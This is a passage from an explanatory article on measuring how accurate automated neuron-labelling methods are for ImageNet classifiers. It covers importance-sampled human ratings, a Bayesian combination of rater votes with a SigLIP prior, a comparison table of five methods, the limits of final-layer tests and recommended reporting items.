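where $\tilde{a}_i$ and $\tilde{c}_i$ are the unit's activation and the concept's presence, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images with a large product contribute most, so it makes sense to choose them more often. SigLIP supplies a rough guess of $\tilde{c}_i$ for this purpose. To avoid a bias, each image gets a weight that cancels its higher chance of selection: an image 100 times as likely to be chosen counts a hundredth as much. This *importance sampling* reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth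 of the ratings.

Mistakes by raters are the other problem. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept in 50 of 50,000 images, one worker would mark about 44 images correctly and 6,500 wrongly, and a majority vote of three would still leave about 2,300 wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the votes with a prior probability $\beta$ that the image shows the concept. After two workers say yes, the probability is

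$$\frac{0.87^2\,\beta}{0.87^2\,\beta + 0.13^2\,(1-\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$ for every image, two yeses from workers give a probability of only 31%. Taking $\beta$ from SigLIP instead cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. But SigLIP's estimate can then outweigh the workers' ratings. Two yeses give 98% if SigLIP's estimate is 50%, but only 4% if it is 0.1%.

Testing each label with 90 images and two raters cost $0.72, so the study's 1,000 combinations of unit and label cost $720. In trials on five units, the estimated correlation was off by about 12% with SigLIP's prior and 16% with the fixed one. These units had clear concepts such as "lizard", so the errors are probably larger for vaguer labels.

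The study compared five methods on 100 units from each of two ImageNet classifiers. One method, MAIA, is a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test hypotheses. The scores are average correlations, with SigLIP's prior in brackets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.178 (0.211) | 0.151 (0.238) |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 (0.182) | 0.123 (0.186) |
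| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 (0.166) | 0.067 (0.090) |
| INVERT | 0.126 (0.164) | 0.077 (0.121) |
| MAIA | 0.122 (0.131) | 0.094 (0.152) |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the method using the whole activation range, whereas the others focus on the highest activations. The two methods that rely on large language models sometimes produced very accurate labels but did no better overall than older methods. Their labels were often too specific and varied more in quality from unit to unit.

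Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the table suggests. With the fixed prior, its margin over the next method is only about 1.2 standard errors for each network. The larger margins with SigLIP's prior may be partly circular, since this version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its labels. Most methods also found their labels using the same ImageNet validation images that people then rated. According to the paper on the metric tests, by some of the same researchers, labels should be found and tested on separate sets of images.

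The study also shows how much a correlation score depends on how it is computed. In a preliminary test that used SigLIP instead of people, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.190 on the ResNet-50's last block and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.153. In the LINE comparison, which also used SigLIP, CLIP-Dissect scored only 0.033 on that network, below Describe-and-Dissect's 0.066. One likely reason is that the two tests convert SigLIP's output into concept scores differently. Network Dissection scored only 0.124 on the ResNet-50 and 0.034 on the transformer in the preliminary test, probably because Broden's vocabulary lacks the animal species needed to describe these units.

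### What the final-layer test leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones, which are probably harder to name. In the standard test, the images and vocabulary also cover every class, so a score of 95% doesn't measure how often hidden units have matching images and words, or what the method does when they don't. The test can't be run on CLIP's image network or DINOv3, which have no class outputs and may have learned many concepts that ImageNet lacks.

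The test also gives a perfect score to an incomplete label, such as "cicada" for the output unit that Casper and colleagues trained to respond to forks as well.

Researchers could make the test more informative by creating gaps on purpose. They could remove all sea lions from the probing images, label the sea lion unit, and check the label on a separate set that includes sea lions. Repeating this for 100 classes would show how often the labels become wrong and how often the check detects the errors. Removing the class name from the vocabulary as well would show whether the method leaves the unit unlabelled or returns a related word such as "seal".

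### What to report

A method can get a high average score by labelling only the easy units. With its original settings, the labelling method FALCON classed only 7, 5 and 15 units as explainable in the last three blocks of a ResNet-18, so Kopf and colleagues had to switch off its thresholds to compare it with other methods. If one method labels 200 of 1,000 units with an average correlation of 0.30 and another labels all 1,000 with an average of 0.20, the first looks better, but counting its 800 unlabelled units as zero lowers its average to 0.06.

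The table lists what readers need to interpret a set of labels, with invented entries for a layer of 2,048 units.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Probing images | 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and 5,000 from an image search to fill gaps |
| Vocabulary | 12,000 caption words without near-duplicates, published as a file |
| Method and threshold | CLIP-Dissect with SoftWPMI; cut-off that 5% of units pass when their activations are shuffled |
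| Concept coverage | 64% of the vocabulary appears in at least 50 images; counted with SigLIP, rare concepts checked by hand |
| Unit coverage | 81% of units reach 80% of their reference level on at least 10 images; levels set from 10 million web images |
| Unlabelled units | 389 not reached by the images, 212 reached but without a good enough word |
| Stability | the median unit keeps its label in 71 of 100 bootstrap runs |
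| Scores on separate images | average correlation of 0.21 on 20,000 images from another collection, compared with 0.01 for random labels; concept presence from SigLIP |

If the test uses generated images, the report should also name the generator, the prompt and the control set. A file listing each unit's label, ratio to the reference level and test score is more useful than the averages, because most readers will want to know whether they can trust a particular unit's label.
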